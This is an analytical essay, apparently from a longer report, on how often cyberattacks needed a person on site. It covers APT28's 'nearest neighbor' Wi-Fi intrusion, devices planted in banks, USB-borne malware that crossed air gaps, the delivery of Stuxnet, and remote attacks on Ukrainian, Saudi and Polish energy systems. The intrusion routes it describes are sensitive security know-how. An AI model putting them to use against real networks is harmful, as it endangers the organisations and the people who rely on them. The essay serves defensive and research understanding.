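Less than four years after the Hague operation, the same GRU unit, which researchers call APT28 or Fancy Bear, carried out the "nearest neighbor" intrusion described earlier. It reached the target's Wi-Fi through hacked organisations nearby, without sending anyone (Koessel, Adair and Lancaster, *The Nearest Neighbor Attack*, Volexity, 2024).

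TechTarget's *Volexity details Russia's novel 'Nearest Neighbor Attack'* (2024) describes an attack on an organisation in Washington, D.C., with projects related to Ukraine. The attackers had working passwords for three employees, and the organisation's Wi-Fi accepted a password alone, unlike its internet-facing services.

Inside a neighbouring organisation's network, the attackers looked for a computer with both a wired connection and a Wi-Fi adapter. They could control it through the wired network and use its adapter to pick up the signal from the building across the street. The computer served the same purpose as the rental car in The Hague. They also hacked a third organisation and, according to SecurityWeek, connected from there by Wi-Fi to both the first neighbour and the target.

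About a month after Volexity thought it had dealt with the intrusion, the attackers returned through the target's guest Wi-Fi. One machine was connected to both the guest network and the internal network, which the organisation had believed were completely separate, and the attackers still had an account password that nobody had reset.

Volexity pointed out that this method removes the risk that someone will identify or detain the attacker on the spot. The four men in The Hague were caught on the spot, although nobody has shown that their capture led the unit to change its methods.

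To use this method, however, the attackers needed valid Wi-Fi passwords, a neighbour they could hack, and a suitable computer within range. The equipment in The Hague was also meant to collect passwords wirelessly with a long-range antenna, and an ordinary office computer next door might not have managed that. The officers did stay in two hotels adjacent to the OPCW, so they could at least have tried the method from a nearby building.

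The case also shows that not every Wi-Fi break-in should be counted as physical. MITRE ATT&CK lists the way in as "Wi-Fi Networks", a label that would also fit a spy connecting from a parked car.

### Devices planted in banks

Criminals have also left hardware inside their targets. The best-known cases are those of DarkVishnya, the group that used cheap laptops and Raspberry Pis. *DarkVishnya* (2018), by the Russian security company Kaspersky, describes robberies at at least eight banks in Eastern Europe during 2017 and 2018, with estimated losses in the tens of millions of dollars. In each case, someone had smuggled a device into a company building and connected it to the network.

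Kaspersky found that some of the devices were in regional offices, sometimes in another country, rather than at headquarters. A thief could therefore choose whichever building was easiest to enter and reach the rest of the bank from there.

Being inside the network also helped the thieves stay hidden. Malware often contacts a server on the internet for instructions, and defenders look for that traffic. DarkVishnya's malware instead opened a connection point on the infected computer and waited for the thieves to connect from inside the bank's network, Kaspersky's Sergey Golovanov told Dark Reading. Where a firewall blocked them, they went through another of the bank's computers that the firewall already allowed through.

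In 2025 Group-IB, another security company, described a similar device at a bank. A group it calls UNC2891 had physically connected a Raspberry Pi to the same network switch as a cash machine and controlled it through a 4G modem. The group hid its backdoor, and investigators could find it only by examining the computers' memory and the network traffic. Red Hot Cyber's *ATMs targeted! Cybersecurity experts reveal an attack campaign targeting ATMs* (2025) reports that the group used a Raspberry Pi to get into two Indonesian banks, in a campaign of three intrusions that began in February 2022.

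Somebody had to install the device in these robberies, and people could also be needed to collect the money, since the thieves took at least part of it as cash. DarkVishnya's losses came partly from fraudulent withdrawals at cash machines, and UNC2891's operation also extended to cash withdrawal. Stealing by bank transfer would avoid the need to collect cash, but the thieves might still need people whose accounts could receive the money.

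It is harder to say whether the thieves needed the device. Remote attackers can reach banks in general. Financial institutions are among the regular targets in the data that Yuldoshkhujaev and colleagues collected, where attackers get in mainly through malicious documents and phishing. But a particular bank may have kept its cash-machine systems separate from anything an emailed attachment could reach. Neither company's findings show whether the thieves had tried a remote attack first.

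Golovanov told ITWeb that such cases are rare, though similar ones had occurred elsewhere, including in Latin America. The two series involve at least ten banks over several years, while Verizon recorded 22,625 breaches of all kinds in a single year. Even if a thousand undiscovered cases of planted devices were added to that year's count, they would make up only about 4% of the new total. The share could be much higher among robberies of cash-machine networks, but nobody has published a count of those.

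### How many visits could be missing?

Security companies see malware and traffic on their customers' machines and networks, but they rarely learn whether an attacker was there in person. Visits tend to become known when a counter-intelligence service catches someone or a government publishes what it knows.

The Canadian case shows how easily investigators could miss an intrusion in which the attackers went to the target. The attackers entered the network with an official's stolen credentials and installed X-agent, malware that the unit also used against FIFA and the athletics federation. Anyone examining only the servers in Canada might have blamed a phishing email. Dutch authorities did not obtain the equipment that tied the officers to the hotel's Wi-Fi until 19 months later.

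The way researchers build their datasets adds to the problem. All the known trips fall within the period that Di Tizio and colleagues covered, and the charges became public 15 months before that period ended. Yet none of the entry methods they list would identify a hotel Wi-Fi break-in as physical. They also looked for extra reports by searching for each group's name together with "CVE", the prefix that identifies known software flaws, which favours reports about exploits over reports about visits. They excluded campaigns without a clear date or attribution.

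Some countries' operations may be almost entirely missing from these data. Yuldoshkhujaev and colleagues count 31 Chinese campaigns against the United States for every American one against China. Part of that gap probably reflects who publishes reports and what they choose to publish. If American and allied services often use agents on site, the data would hardly show it.

Many remote campaigns also stay secret, so the recorded share of campaigns with physical entry is distorted only if the two kinds reach the public record at different rates. If a remote campaign is R times as likely to become public as one with physical entry, the true odds of physical entry are R times the recorded odds. The record has one campaign with physical entry and 351 others, so a true share of s requires R = 351 × s/(1 − s).

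The table applies this formula to the original count and to a more generous one that adds five trips: two to Rio and one each to Lausanne, Kuala Lumpur and The Hague. The generous count treats each trip as a separate campaign, although the two to Rio were arguably part of the same campaign, and it includes the failed attempt in The Hague.

| True share with physical entry | R needed with 1 recorded case | R needed with 6 recorded cases |
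|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18 | 3 |
| 10% | 39 | 6.5 |
| 25% | 117 | 19.5 |
| 50% | 351 | 58.5 |

Even on the generous count, physical entry could feature in half of all state-backed campaigns only if remote campaigns were nearly 60 times as likely as physical ones to become public. If one in three remote campaigns became public, to pick a number for illustration, fewer than one in 170 physical campaigns could. Physical campaigns would have to be extraordinarily well hidden, yet a single Dutch operation exposed several trips at once. A true share of 5% or 10% is much more plausible, since investigators could well be three to seven times as likely to publish a remote intrusion as a visit.

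APT28 offers a rough check because the seized equipment revealed an unusual amount about its travel. Yuldoshkhujaev and colleagues attribute 64 campaigns to the group over the decade. If the five trips were added to those 64, visits would make up about 7% of the total, about 25 times the share in the hand-coded data. The comparison is loose because a trip and a reported campaign are different units, and other teams may have travelled with equipment that nobody seized.

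APT28 may also be unusual. According to Sherman, the British government said in 2018 that another GRU unit, Sandworm, had carried out its operations remotely from Russia, and no similar on-site operations by Russia's foreign intelligence service have come to light. Sherman also warns that the few public cases may not be representative. The figure of 0.28% is therefore too low to use as an estimate of how often spies visit their targets. Several per cent is plausible, but a majority would require concealment on a scale for which there is no evidence.

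Even a correct average would be a poor guide to how attackers will approach an individual target. The officers went to Rio and Lausanne to reach a few people whose accounts gave access to particular records. The 252 other campaigns that began with an email are weak evidence that an intelligence service could get those records without travelling.

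## How has malware reached networks with no internet connection?

An air-gapped network has no Wi-Fi that attackers could join from the building next door, as APT28 did with another target, so it is where they should be most likely to need someone on site. Malware has got into such networks many times, usually on a USB drive that somebody carried in. That person was more often an employee who didn't know what was on the drive than an agent of the attackers.

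### Why files still cross an air gap

According to the Slovak security company ESET (2021), organisations commonly air-gap voting systems and the industrial systems that run pipelines, power grids and nuclear centrifuges, keeping them off all other networks. Trend Micro's *A Look at the Threats to Air-Gapped Systems* adds that some computers are offline only because of cost or poor connectivity.

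People usually still carry some data across an air gap by hand, because those who work on the isolated computers need software and files from outside. In Dark Reading's *USB Devices the Common Denominator in All Attacks on Air-Gapped Systems*, ESET's Alexis Dorais-Joncas describes an administrator who downloads a software installer, copies it to a USB drive and walks from one offline machine to the next. Japan's army keeps classified information on a closed network, and soldiers bring in outside data on USB sticks when they have to.

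### ESET's 17 frameworks

Dorais-Joncas and colleagues at ESET reviewed every publicly known malware framework (a set of malicious programs that work together) built for air-gapped networks. They counted 17 over 15 years, four of which came to light in the first half of 2020. All 17 used USB drives to carry data across the gap, and all attacked Windows computers. They were all built for spying, though at least one could also do sabotage.

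More than 75% of the frameworks, so at least 13, used malicious shortcut files or autorun files on those drives. A shortcut is an icon that opens another file, and an autorun file tells Windows what to do when someone plugs in a drive. The share that needed nothing from the user except plugging in the drive may be much smaller than 75%. Some shortcuts, most famously Stuxnet's, exploited a Windows flaw that ran the code automatically, but others did nothing until someone clicked on them. *Jumping the air gap*, Dorais-Joncas and Muñoz's conference slides on the study, classes the abuse of autorun as something the user triggers unknowingly. The 75% also includes frameworks that used these files only to spread between machines on the air-gapped side.

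ESET's study counted malware only if it set up a hidden offline channel, two-way or outward only, between an air-gapped system and the attacker, which limits what the study can prove. The rule would exclude an accidental infection that had no way to send data back, as the Conficker case at a nuclear plant may have been. It would also exclude a technician who copied secret files by hand without malware.

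Malware had to move data by some means other than a network to meet the rule, so the study can't be used to estimate how often attackers do without such means. It is better evidence of which means they chose, because malware that communicated by radio, sound or CD would also have qualified, and ESET found none. But the study covers only 17 frameworks. Even if they were a random sample, which they are not, the 95% interval would allow up to 18% of all such malware to use something other than USB drives.

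Other counts are higher. *RAMBO* (2024), a paper on leaking data by radio, mentions more than 25 reported pieces of malware aimed at highly secured and air-gapped networks. All 14 that it names are on ESET's list.

### How the drive does the work

ESET calls most of the frameworks "connected" because the attackers can run the whole operation remotely. They first infect an internet-connected computer at the target organisation. Where researchers know how, the attackers used ordinary means such as an emailed attachment or link. When someone later plugs a USB drive into that computer, the malware copies itself onto the drive.

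Eventually, that person or a colleague takes the drive to an air-gapped computer. The malware runs there by exploiting a flaw or when the user opens what looks like a normal document or installer. It collects files and hides them on the drive. When someone plugs the drive back into the connected computer, the malware there sends the files to the attackers over the internet.

The Equation Group, which researchers link to America's National Security Agency, had a tool called Fanny that used a hidden storage area on a USB stick. According to *Unraveling Shadows* (2024), the attackers could put commands in this area, and Fanny would carry them out the next time someone plugged the stick into an isolated machine.

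About half of the 17 frameworks could only send data out. Attackers using these could not correct a mistake or follow up on an interesting discovery, and the malware did only what they had programmed in advance. Most of the two-way frameworks accepted just a few simple commands, such as one to steal files whose names matched a pattern.

### Couriers and agents

The rarer "offline" frameworks involve no internet-connected computer. ESET concludes that they rely on an operator or collaborator on the ground, who prepares the drive, runs the malware on the target machine and takes the data away. In what Dorais-Joncas calls "the James Bond scenario", an attacker gets to the machine in person, uses the malware to copy the targeted files, then unplugs the drive and leaves, with nothing left installed.

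The Hacker News (2021) names three offline frameworks: Brutal Kangaroo, EZCheese and ProjectSauron. A framework with a connected side can also need someone to act knowingly. In a case that Dorais-Joncas and Muñoz describe, apparently USBCulprit, malware on a connected computer put a program on a drive, but a person had to start it deliberately on the offline computer.

The table sorts the 17 cases by who most likely carried the malware into the networks with no internet connection. Some of the deliberate cases may also have involved a willing helper.

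| Label | Frameworks | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate presence | Brutal Kangaroo, EZCheese, ProjectSauron, USBCulprit | 4 |
| Unwitting courier | Agent.BTZ, Fanny, Ramsay, USBStealer | 4 |
| Probably unwitting courier | Flame, Gauss, miniFlame, PlugX, Retro, USBFerry | 6 |
| Undetermined | Emotional Simian, Stuxnet, USB Thief | 3 |

The six "probable" cases are counted by default as needing only an unwitting courier, because ESET describes most frameworks as connected and nothing specific suggests that these six needed an agent. If that coding is correct, an unwitting courier was enough for at least ten of the 17, and between four and seven needed a knowing participant.

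Researchers know Brutal Kangaroo, EZCheese and Emotional Simian only from Vault 7, a leak of CIA documents. They have never found samples in use, so the classifications of these three frameworks describe how they were meant to work. Of the other 14 frameworks, two needed someone to be deliberately present, ten probably used an unwitting courier and two are undetermined.

Even a well-known case can be hard to classify. Agent.BTZ got into American military networks in 2008 when someone plugged an infected USB drive into a laptop attached to US Central Command. *ETHERLED* (2022) states that a foreign intelligence agency supplied infected drives to the base. Antipov (2026), in *Четырнадцать месяцев позора Пентагона после похода за флешками в соседний ларек*, traces the infection to drives from a nearby stall. On either account, whoever plugged in the drive brought in the malware unwittingly.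 But if an intelligence agency planted infected drives in a local shop, it probably needed somebody there to do so.

The count also probably understates how often someone on site carried out the attack deliberately. Security companies learn about new malware largely from their products' reports, and products on an air-gapped network send none. A connected framework leaves part of its code on an internet-connected computer, where those products can catch it. An agent who plugs in a drive, copies some files and leaves with the drive may leave nothing to find. The table also counts frameworks, and one may have infected a single machine while another infected hundreds, so its shares are not shares of intrusions or victims.

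### Cases since 2021

Attackers have kept using USB drives. The most detailed recent case involves GoldenJackal, an espionage group that ESET has not attributed to any country. In October 2024 ESET reported detecting the group's tools at a South Asian embassy in Belarus in 2019 and 2021, and repeatedly at a government organisation in a European Union country between May 2022 and March 2024. The group had built two separate toolsets for air-gapped systems in five years, which ESET considered quite unusual.

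By ESET's reconstruction, the 2019 attack on the embassy depended on people carrying a drive across the gap about four times:

1. Someone took the drive from an infected internet-connected computer to an offline one. The drive held a malicious program that probably looked like a folder, and the user opened it.
2. The drive went back with a description of the offline computer. Malware on the connected computer sent this to the attackers' server, which returned more programs.
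3. The drive carried those programs to the offline computer, where they ran without anyone clicking on anything.
4. The drive returned with stolen files, which went out over the internet.

Part of this account is inferred, because ESET never found the program that first infected the drive or the one that copied files onto it. ESET also doesn't know how GoldenJackal got into the connected computers, so initial access counts as unknown. The spread to the offline machines and the removal of data both count as the work of an unwitting courier.

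The evidence for other cases is less complete. *PIXHELL Attack* (2024) mentions a suspected Chinese-linked campaign in 2022 that used more than 15 malicious programs to take data from air-gapped systems at industrial organisations in Eastern Europe. In December 2025 the security company Zscaler discovered a campaign by APT37, a North Korean group, with tools for passing commands and data in both directions through USB drives. *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (Park, 2026) explains that one of these tools hides the files on a drive and replaces them with shortcuts of the same names. People who try to open their own documents from the drive on another computer run the shortcut instead and infect that computer. Park's analysis identifies no air-gapped victim, so the campaign is evidence of APT37's capabilities but not yet evidence that the group has reached an air-gapped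 network.

In Japan, USB drives seem to have carried malware before they reached the army. The newspaper Nikkei Asia found that the army had received counterfeit drives in March 2024, during relief work after an earthquake, as Cluley (2026) reports in *USB drives carrying China-linked malware infected Japanese military networks*. Nobody noticed until February 2025, when a soldier reported a slow computer. Six of the eight drives were infected, according to Newsweek's *Fake USB Sticks Spread China-Linked Virus in Japan's Army* (2026). Soldiers had connected the infected drives to more than 50 computers, nearly half of which handled classified data, even though the rules required them to scan external drives on receipt and during use.

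The soldiers carried the malware unknowingly. Whether the people who delivered the drives did too depends on who infected the drives and whether the army was the intended target. A Chinese hacking group had used the same malware before, but that alone does not show that the group used these drives to target the army.

### Sound, light, heat and radio

Many researchers have looked for ways to get data across an air gap without a removable drive. The best known is Mordechai Guri of Ben-Gurion University in Israel. Schneier on Security's *Jumping Air Gaps* (2018) lists some of the methods Guri's team has demonstrated. Malware can vary the noise of a computer's fan, change the air temperature in patterns that a nearby computer's sensors pick up, or blink a hard drive's light at a camera on a drone outside the window. Later demonstrations used radio waves from memory chips, sound from a screen,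 and the lights on a network card. *SPECTER Attack Uses USB Power Signals to Leak Data From Air-Gapped PCs* (Ahmed, 2026) describes the newest method, which leaks data by switching USB power on and off. This can show up as changes in how a phone charges.

None of these methods has a documented use in a real intrusion. In 2021, ESET found no actual or suspected case among the 17 frameworks. It knew of alleged sightings elsewhere, but nobody had published a peer-reviewed analysis of one. Since then, GoldenJackal's and APT37's tools have also relied on USB drives. The gap in ESET's data applies here too, because a radio signal inside a secure building would leave even less evidence than a drive.

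The methods also work only if malware is already on the computer that sends the data. In slides for the 2018 Black Hat security conference, Guri assumes that the attacker already has malware on the air-gapped network and wants to get data out. *GAIROSCOPE* (2022), which describes a way to send data to the motion sensor in a nearby phone, lists a supply-chain attack, a malicious insider and a deceived worker as the ways to plant that malware.

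Once the malware is inside, a hidden channel could send data out, so the attackers would not need a courier to carry it. In GAIROSCOPE's scenario, the receiver is a worker's or visitor's phone, so a person still brings a device close to the target, though perhaps only by coming to work. If an internet-connected computer were already within range, nobody would have to bring a receiver. The range is usually short, and the full title of *COVID-bit* (2022), another radio method, includes a warning to keep at least two metres away.

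### Did the attackers need a person?

Something physical has to cross a real air gap before malware can run on the other side. Apart from the few cases of uncertain origin, every recorded case fits this rule. But the rule is close to true by definition, because when attackers get through over a network, people usually conclude that there was no air gap.

*PIXHELL Attack* cites a 2018 report by the US Department of Homeland Security that Russian hackers had compromised air-gapped systems at American electric utilities through outside vendors. If the vendors had a network connection into those systems, the systems were not actually isolated, and neither was the guest Wi-Fi through which APT28 returned to its target. No one knows how many supposedly air-gapped networks have a forgotten link of this kind, and an attacker who can't send someone to the site has a strong reason to look for one.

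Attackers usually did not need a person of their own to reach a network that was truly isolated. They needed access to a connected computer, malware that could work largely unsupervised, and an employee who moved files between the two sides as part of the job. The first two are hard software problems. ESET attributes all 17 frameworks to advanced persistent threat groups and considers air-gapped networks much more expensive to attack than connected ones.

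It is less clear whether the agents in the deliberate cases were needed. Some targets may have had no regular traffic of USB drives to exploit. At others, an unwitting courier might have done just as well, though only an agent could choose the machine and the day and remove the evidence afterwards. Without an agent, attackers depend on other people's routines. GoldenJackal's malware marked every drive it encountered and loaded programs only onto those that had been in both a connected and an offline computer. If the embassy's staff had kept separate drives for the two, the malware might never have loaded them.

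## Did Stuxnet and other attacks on machinery need people on site?

The Stuxnet malware sabotaged uranium centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant. An agent of Dutch intelligence apparently took the 2007 version into the plant, and employees of Iranian contractors most likely carried in the 2009 and 2010 versions unknowingly. Other attackers have cut off power and heating and stopped a turbine without sending anyone to the site, but all of that equipment was connected to a network in some way.

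### The 2007 version

Natanz enriched uranium by spinning a gas, uranium hexafluoride, in thousands of centrifuges grouped into cascades of 164. Industrial controllers, small computers with no screen or keyboard, worked the valves and set the centrifuges' speeds. Engineers programmed the controllers on Windows computers, using Siemens software called Step 7. The control systems had no internet connection.

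The oldest version anyone has analysed is Stuxnet 0.5. McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, in *Stuxnet 0.5*, date its control servers to November 2005 and its first known appearance, on a public malware-scanning service, to November 2007. This version spread only by infecting Step 7 project files, in which engineers keep a controller's program. Opening an infected file in Step 7 infected the computer, which could then pass the sabotage code to a controller. The file reached another machine only if somebody carried it on a drive or sent it, for example by email.

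Stuxnet's code closed valves in six of the 18 cascades in a module, so that gas could enter the centrifuges but not leave. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) explains that the code first recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop, so the operators' screens showed nothing wrong. Langner, a specialist in industrial control systems, thinks the aim was to wear the rotors out early, since destroying hundreds at once would have given the sabotage away.

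The Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant has published two accounts of how this version got in. When it published the first in 2019, its reporter Huib Modderkolk also co-wrote an English-language article for Yahoo News. According to that article, *Revealed* (Zetter and Modderkolk, 2019), the CIA and Israel's Mossad asked the Dutch intelligence service, the AIVD, for help in 2004, and the AIVD had already recruited an Iranian engineer.

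The engineer set up two front companies. The first never got into Natanz, partly because the Iranians were suspicious of it. The second had Israeli help, and through it the engineer entered the plant as a mechanic several times in 2007. The attackers used what he learned to update their code, and made their last changes on 24 September.

NL Times' *Netherlands played crucial role in sabotaging Iran's nuclear program* summarizes the newspaper's account, in which the engineer carried the malware in on a USB stick at around that time. Four intelligence sources, Dutch and foreign, confirmed the AIVD's part to the newspaper. Zetter and Modderkolk are less definite about the last step. They write that he either plugged the stick into the control systems himself or infected the computer of a plant engineer, who then unknowingly took the code to the controllers.

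In January 2024 de Volkskrant named a different man, Erik van Sabben, a Dutch engineer who worked for a heavy transport company in Dubai, did business in Iran and had an Iranian wife. The newspaper had spent two years on the story and spoken to dozens of people, 19 of them from the AIVD and its military counterpart, according to Dutch News' *Dutch engineer carried out Iranian nuclear sabotage*. One source told the newspaper that the malware was on a water pump van Sabben installed at Natanz, according to SecurityWeek's *Dutch Engineer Used Water Pump to Get Billion-Dollar Stuxnet Malware Into Iranian*. Michael Hayden, who ran the CIA at the time of the sabotage, could not confirm this because the information is still classified. Van Sabben died in a motorcycle accident, two years after the sabotage according to Dutch News but two weeks after it according to SecurityWeek.

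The two accounts disagree about who the agent was and what he carried. They agree that someone the AIVD had recruited went into the complex under cover. This isn't independent confirmation, because both accounts come from the same newspaper and rest largely on anonymous intelligence sources. The 19 people from two secret services also can't be counted as 19 separate witnesses. Erasmus School of Law's *The Stuxnet Operation* quotes the researcher Wouter Scherpenisse, who considers the AIVD's active participation an assumption that nobody can state with certainty.

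The pump account also has a technical problem. Langner told SecurityWeek that "a water pump cannot carry a copy of Stuxnet". The design of Stuxnet 0.5 supports him, because it needed a Step 7 project file and a Windows computer to open it, and a pump has neither. Perhaps the pump came with a laptop, or with a project file for the controller that would run it. The pump would then have given van Sabben access to the site and a file would have carried the malware, making the two accounts fairly similar. But that is a guess, and SecurityWeek's report leaves open whether the attackers used a pump, a USB stick or both.

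How to code this version depends partly on what the agent knew. According to Cyber Daily, van Sabben and the AIVD knew that the operation would delay Iran's nuclear programme, but not how or with what sort of malware. If so, he knowingly went to the plant for an intelligence service, though he may not have known what was in his luggage. That makes him a willing helper and the delivery a deliberate presence. He would be an unwitting courier only if he had thought he was fitting a pump for an ordinary customer, which is hard to believe because the AIVD had recruited him two years earlier.

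It is less clear that the attackers needed him to deliver the code. Engineers at Natanz routinely loaded programs into the control systems from USB sticks, so an infected project file from a hacked contractor might also have reached them. Liam O Murchu, one of the Symantec researchers who analyzed Stuxnet, told Zetter and Modderkolk that the attackers perhaps could not yet deliver the code without someone on the ground. They could two years later.

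### The 2009 and 2010 versions

Researchers have recovered three more versions, which the attackers compiled in June 2009, March 2010 and April 2010. These changed the speed of the rotors instead of interfering with the valves. They raised it from the normal 63,000 revolutions per minute to 84,600 for 15 minutes and, about a month later, lowered it to 120 before raising it again. They also spread by themselves over local networks and on USB sticks, using Windows flaws that Microsoft had not yet patched.

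Every copy of these versions kept a log of the computers it had passed through. The dossier that the security company Symantec updated in February 2011 draws on 3,280 copies, from which its researchers traced about 12,000 infections back to ten starting points in five organisations. All five had a presence in Iran. Symantec did not name them, but Kaspersky's *Stuxnet* (2014) did:

- **Foolad Technic**, which builds automation systems for steel and power plants. The attackers infected the same computer there in 2009 and 2010.
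- **Behpajooh**, another automation company in the same city, Isfahan. All three versions started there.
- **Neda**, an industrial group under American sanctions.
- **Control-Gostar Jahed**, which designs and installs control systems.
- **Kala**, probably Kalaye Electric, where Iran had developed and tested its centrifuges.

How the malware got into these companies is mostly unknown. The first infection, at Foolad Technic, came 12 hours after the attackers compiled the code, which Kaspersky considers too short for a USB stick to have travelled from the attackers to the victim. This argument is weak because the attackers could have sent the file over the internet to someone in Isfahan who then carried it in on a USB stick, and because Symantec warns that wrongly set clocks could have distorted any of the times.

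The evidence for a USB stick is better at Kala. Three computers there were infected on 11 May 2010, and Symantec concluded that someone had plugged the same infected stick into all of them. Two of the recorded times are 17 seconds apart, which would be fast for one stick unless the machines were side by side or their clocks disagreed. It is unclear whether that person knew what was on the stick.

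The malware still had to get from the contractors to Natanz. Zetter and Modderkolk describe the contractors' employees as unwitting couriers, and Langner thinks they carried infected laptops and USB sticks into the plant and connected them to its most critical systems. This is the most plausible route, but it is inferred from the companies' line of work. In the logs Kaspersky had, the infections at Neda and Control-Gostar Jahed never spread beyond those companies. The infection that spread most widely went from Behpajooh to Iran's largest steelmaker in April 2010, then to thousands of other computers, some of them in Russia and Belarus.

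The coding for each version is therefore as follows.

| Version | First organisation entered | Way to the controllers | Sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Natanz itself: willing helper and deliberate presence | The same agent, or an unwitting courier on the plant's staff | Software only |
| June 2009 | Foolad Technic, Behpajooh, Neda, Control-Gostar Jahed: unknown | Unwitting courier (inferred) | Software only |
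| March 2010 | Behpajooh: unknown | Unwitting courier (inferred) | Software only |
| April 2010 | Foolad Technic and Behpajooh: unknown. Kala: someone with a USB stick, willing or unwitting | Unwitting courier (inferred) | Software only |

O Murchu suspects that the attackers changed their method because they no longer needed an agent. Langner suggests that they changed it because they had lost their agent, and adds that other parties may have installed the system that controlled the rotors' speed.

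Either way, the change exposed the operation, because malware that depends on strangers to carry it has to infect many computers to reach the right one. A small Belarusian security company found the malware in June 2010, and by that September Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected machines, roughly 60% of them in Iran. The 2007 version spread much less, and it sat on a public scanning service for years before anyone understood what it was.

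### The plans and the test centrifuges

The human work behind Stuxnet included learning about the target before getting the code into Natanz. Stuxnet 0.5 searched Step 7 projects for the labels that engineers give to each device. A label such as PV-A21-8-160 identifies a valve, the module and cascade it belongs to, and its centrifuge. The code checked whether the labels fitted a cascade with 15 stages and 164 centrifuges, scored every cascade it found and attacked the six with the highest scores.

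The malware thus gathered some information inside the plant on its own. But somebody had to tell the programmers beforehand how a cascade at Natanz was arranged and how Iranian engineers named its parts. The attackers also manipulated the pressure sensors in such detail that Langner jokes about how much their informant may have known about the plant.

A remote attacker could have stolen much of this. Symantec speculates that either an insider or an earlier piece of malware stole the design documents. Later versions of Stuxnet collected information about the Step 7 projects on the computers they infected. Kaspersky notes that Foolad Technic's network must have held drawings and plans for many of Iran's largest industrial sites. Western services also had some experience with remote theft, since the AIVD had broken into the email of an Iranian defence organisation in 2000.

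Stolen plans go out of date, though. Langner notes that a small change at the plant could have made the valve attack useless, and that Iran did later change the number of centrifuges in a cascade. An agent who returned every few weeks would have noticed such changes. Malware that kept sending out new project files could also have revealed them, if it could get the files out of an isolated network.

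Stuxnet required tests on real centrifuges that stolen documents could not have replaced. In 2003 American and British intelligence intercepted a ship carrying thousands of centrifuge components to Libya, for the same model that Iran used. The United States flew these and other Libyan parts to Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee and to a site in Israel, where scientists assembled and studied the machines. According to Zetter and Modderkolk, a sabotage test on centrifuges in 2006 persuaded President George W. Bush to authorise the operation.

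Langner had inferred from the code alone that such tests must have taken place. He argues that the attackers would have needed a working cascade filled with uranium hexafluoride, because changes in pressure and speed affect empty centrifuges quite differently. A computer simulation might have replaced some of this testing, but its builders would have needed measurements from real centrifuges to check its accuracy.

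How much testing an attacker needs also depends on how subtle the damage has to be. Stuxnet's developers wanted centrifuges to fail at a rate that would look like bad engineering, so they had to know when to stop. For catastrophic destruction, Langner writes, "one would simply have to sit and wait" while the pressure rose. Few targets are as unusual as Natanz. Power stations and chemical plants use standard controllers made by a handful of manufacturers, and an attacker can buy them.

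A smaller part of the Stuxnet operation may have required a break-in. Two of the later versions carried digital certificates stolen from two hardware companies, Realtek and JMicron, which made the malware look like legitimate software. Because the companies' offices were close together, Symantec suggested that someone may have entered them and stolen the certificates. The location of the offices is weak evidence of a break-in, since malware on the companies' computers could have copied the same files.

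### Attacks from a distance

Attackers have repeatedly interrupted power and heating without anyone on site. On 23 December 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity companies by opening circuit breakers from the operators' own screens. Months earlier, they had emailed malicious Office documents to employees, then collected passwords until they could log in to the control systems. They also overwrote the software in devices that linked the control rooms to the substations, so the companies could not switch the power back on remotely. Crews drove out and closed the breakers by hand, and power returned within about six hours.

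A year later, malware called Industroyer sent similar commands automatically at a transmission substation near Kyiv, and part of the city lost power for about an hour. The attackers are usually suspected of getting in through phishing, but the public evidence does not settle it. Dragos, an American industrial-security company, later argued that they had planned something worse. Their malware also tried, but failed, to disable the relays that protect equipment from dangerous currents. If it had succeeded, engineers who hurried to restore power might have damaged their own lines.

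In 2017 attackers got into the safety system of a Saudi petrochemical plant. The system shuts the plant down when pressure or temperature becomes dangerous, so someone who controls it could let an accident happen. The attackers' malware, Triton, instead tripped the system, and the plant had two emergency shutdowns that year. A physical key switch on the safety controllers could have blocked remote reprogramming, but somebody had left it in the position that allowed it.

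The key switch is hard to classify. Someone had turned it by hand, which the attackers could not have done themselves, but the employee who left it in that position carried nothing for them and did nothing during the attack. It does not count as a human step here because it is closer to an unpatched server than to an infected USB stick. If the switch had been in the right position, the attackers would probably have needed someone in the control room, or would have had to wait until an employee moved it.

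In January 2024, more than 600 apartment buildings in Lviv, Ukraine, lost their heating for almost two days in freezing weather. Dragos linked the outage to malware it calls FrostyGoop, which sends commands to heating controllers over a standard industrial protocol. The attackers probably got in about nine months earlier through a flaw in an internet-facing router. Their commands made the controllers report wrong measurements, and the heating system malfunctioned.

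The best-documented recent attack, in Poland on 29 December 2025, hit at least 30 wind and solar farms and a heat and power plant that serves almost half a million customers. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) describes how the attackers entered the farms through internet-facing remote-access devices that required only a password. Many of the controllers behind these devices still had the manufacturers' default logins. The attackers loaded corrupted software onto some controllers, which made them restart endlessly, and deleted the files on others.

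The farms lost contact with the grid operators but went on generating electricity. After stealing data from the large plant for months, the attackers tried to wipe its computers, but security software blocked the attempt. According to The Hacker News (2026), CERT Polska blamed a group linked to Russia's FSB security service, while ESET and Dragos attributed the attack with moderate confidence to a different group.

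In August 2026 CERT Polska (2026) disclosed that the same campaign had also hit a smaller heat and power plant, one that nobody had mentioned in public before. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) reconstructs the route, which went through equipment its owners had probably thought of as out of reach:

1. The attackers broke into a wind farm's remote-access device over the internet.
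2. From there they logged in to a mobile router that connected the farm to the grid operator over a private mobile network, separate from the internet.
3. They scanned the private network and found a controller at the heat and power plant, which still had its default password.
4. Through this controller they entered the plant's own control network and explored it for a week.
5. On the morning of 29 December they stopped three Siemens controllers and set passwords on them to keep the operators out.

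A steam turbine and the water treatment system shut down. The operators reset the controllers, reloaded their programs from backups and restarted the plant after a short outage, while the attackers were still in the network. None of the 50,000 residents who depend on the plant lost heat. Plant staff at first blamed contractors who were doing maintenance that day.

That mistake suggests the record of remote attacks is incomplete too. The plant reported the stoppage only for information, and CERT Polska investigated because it already knew about the other attacks. If there had been no other attacks that day, the case might have been recorded as an engineer's error.

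In the oldest case here, the attacker had to be nearby. Vitek Boden had worked for the contractor that installed the sewage control system in Maroochy Shire, Australia. In early 2000 he drove around the district with a laptop and a two-way radio and sent false commands to pumping stations at least 46 times over about two months. Roughly 800,000 litres of raw sewage ran into parks, rivers and a hotel's grounds before the police stopped his car.

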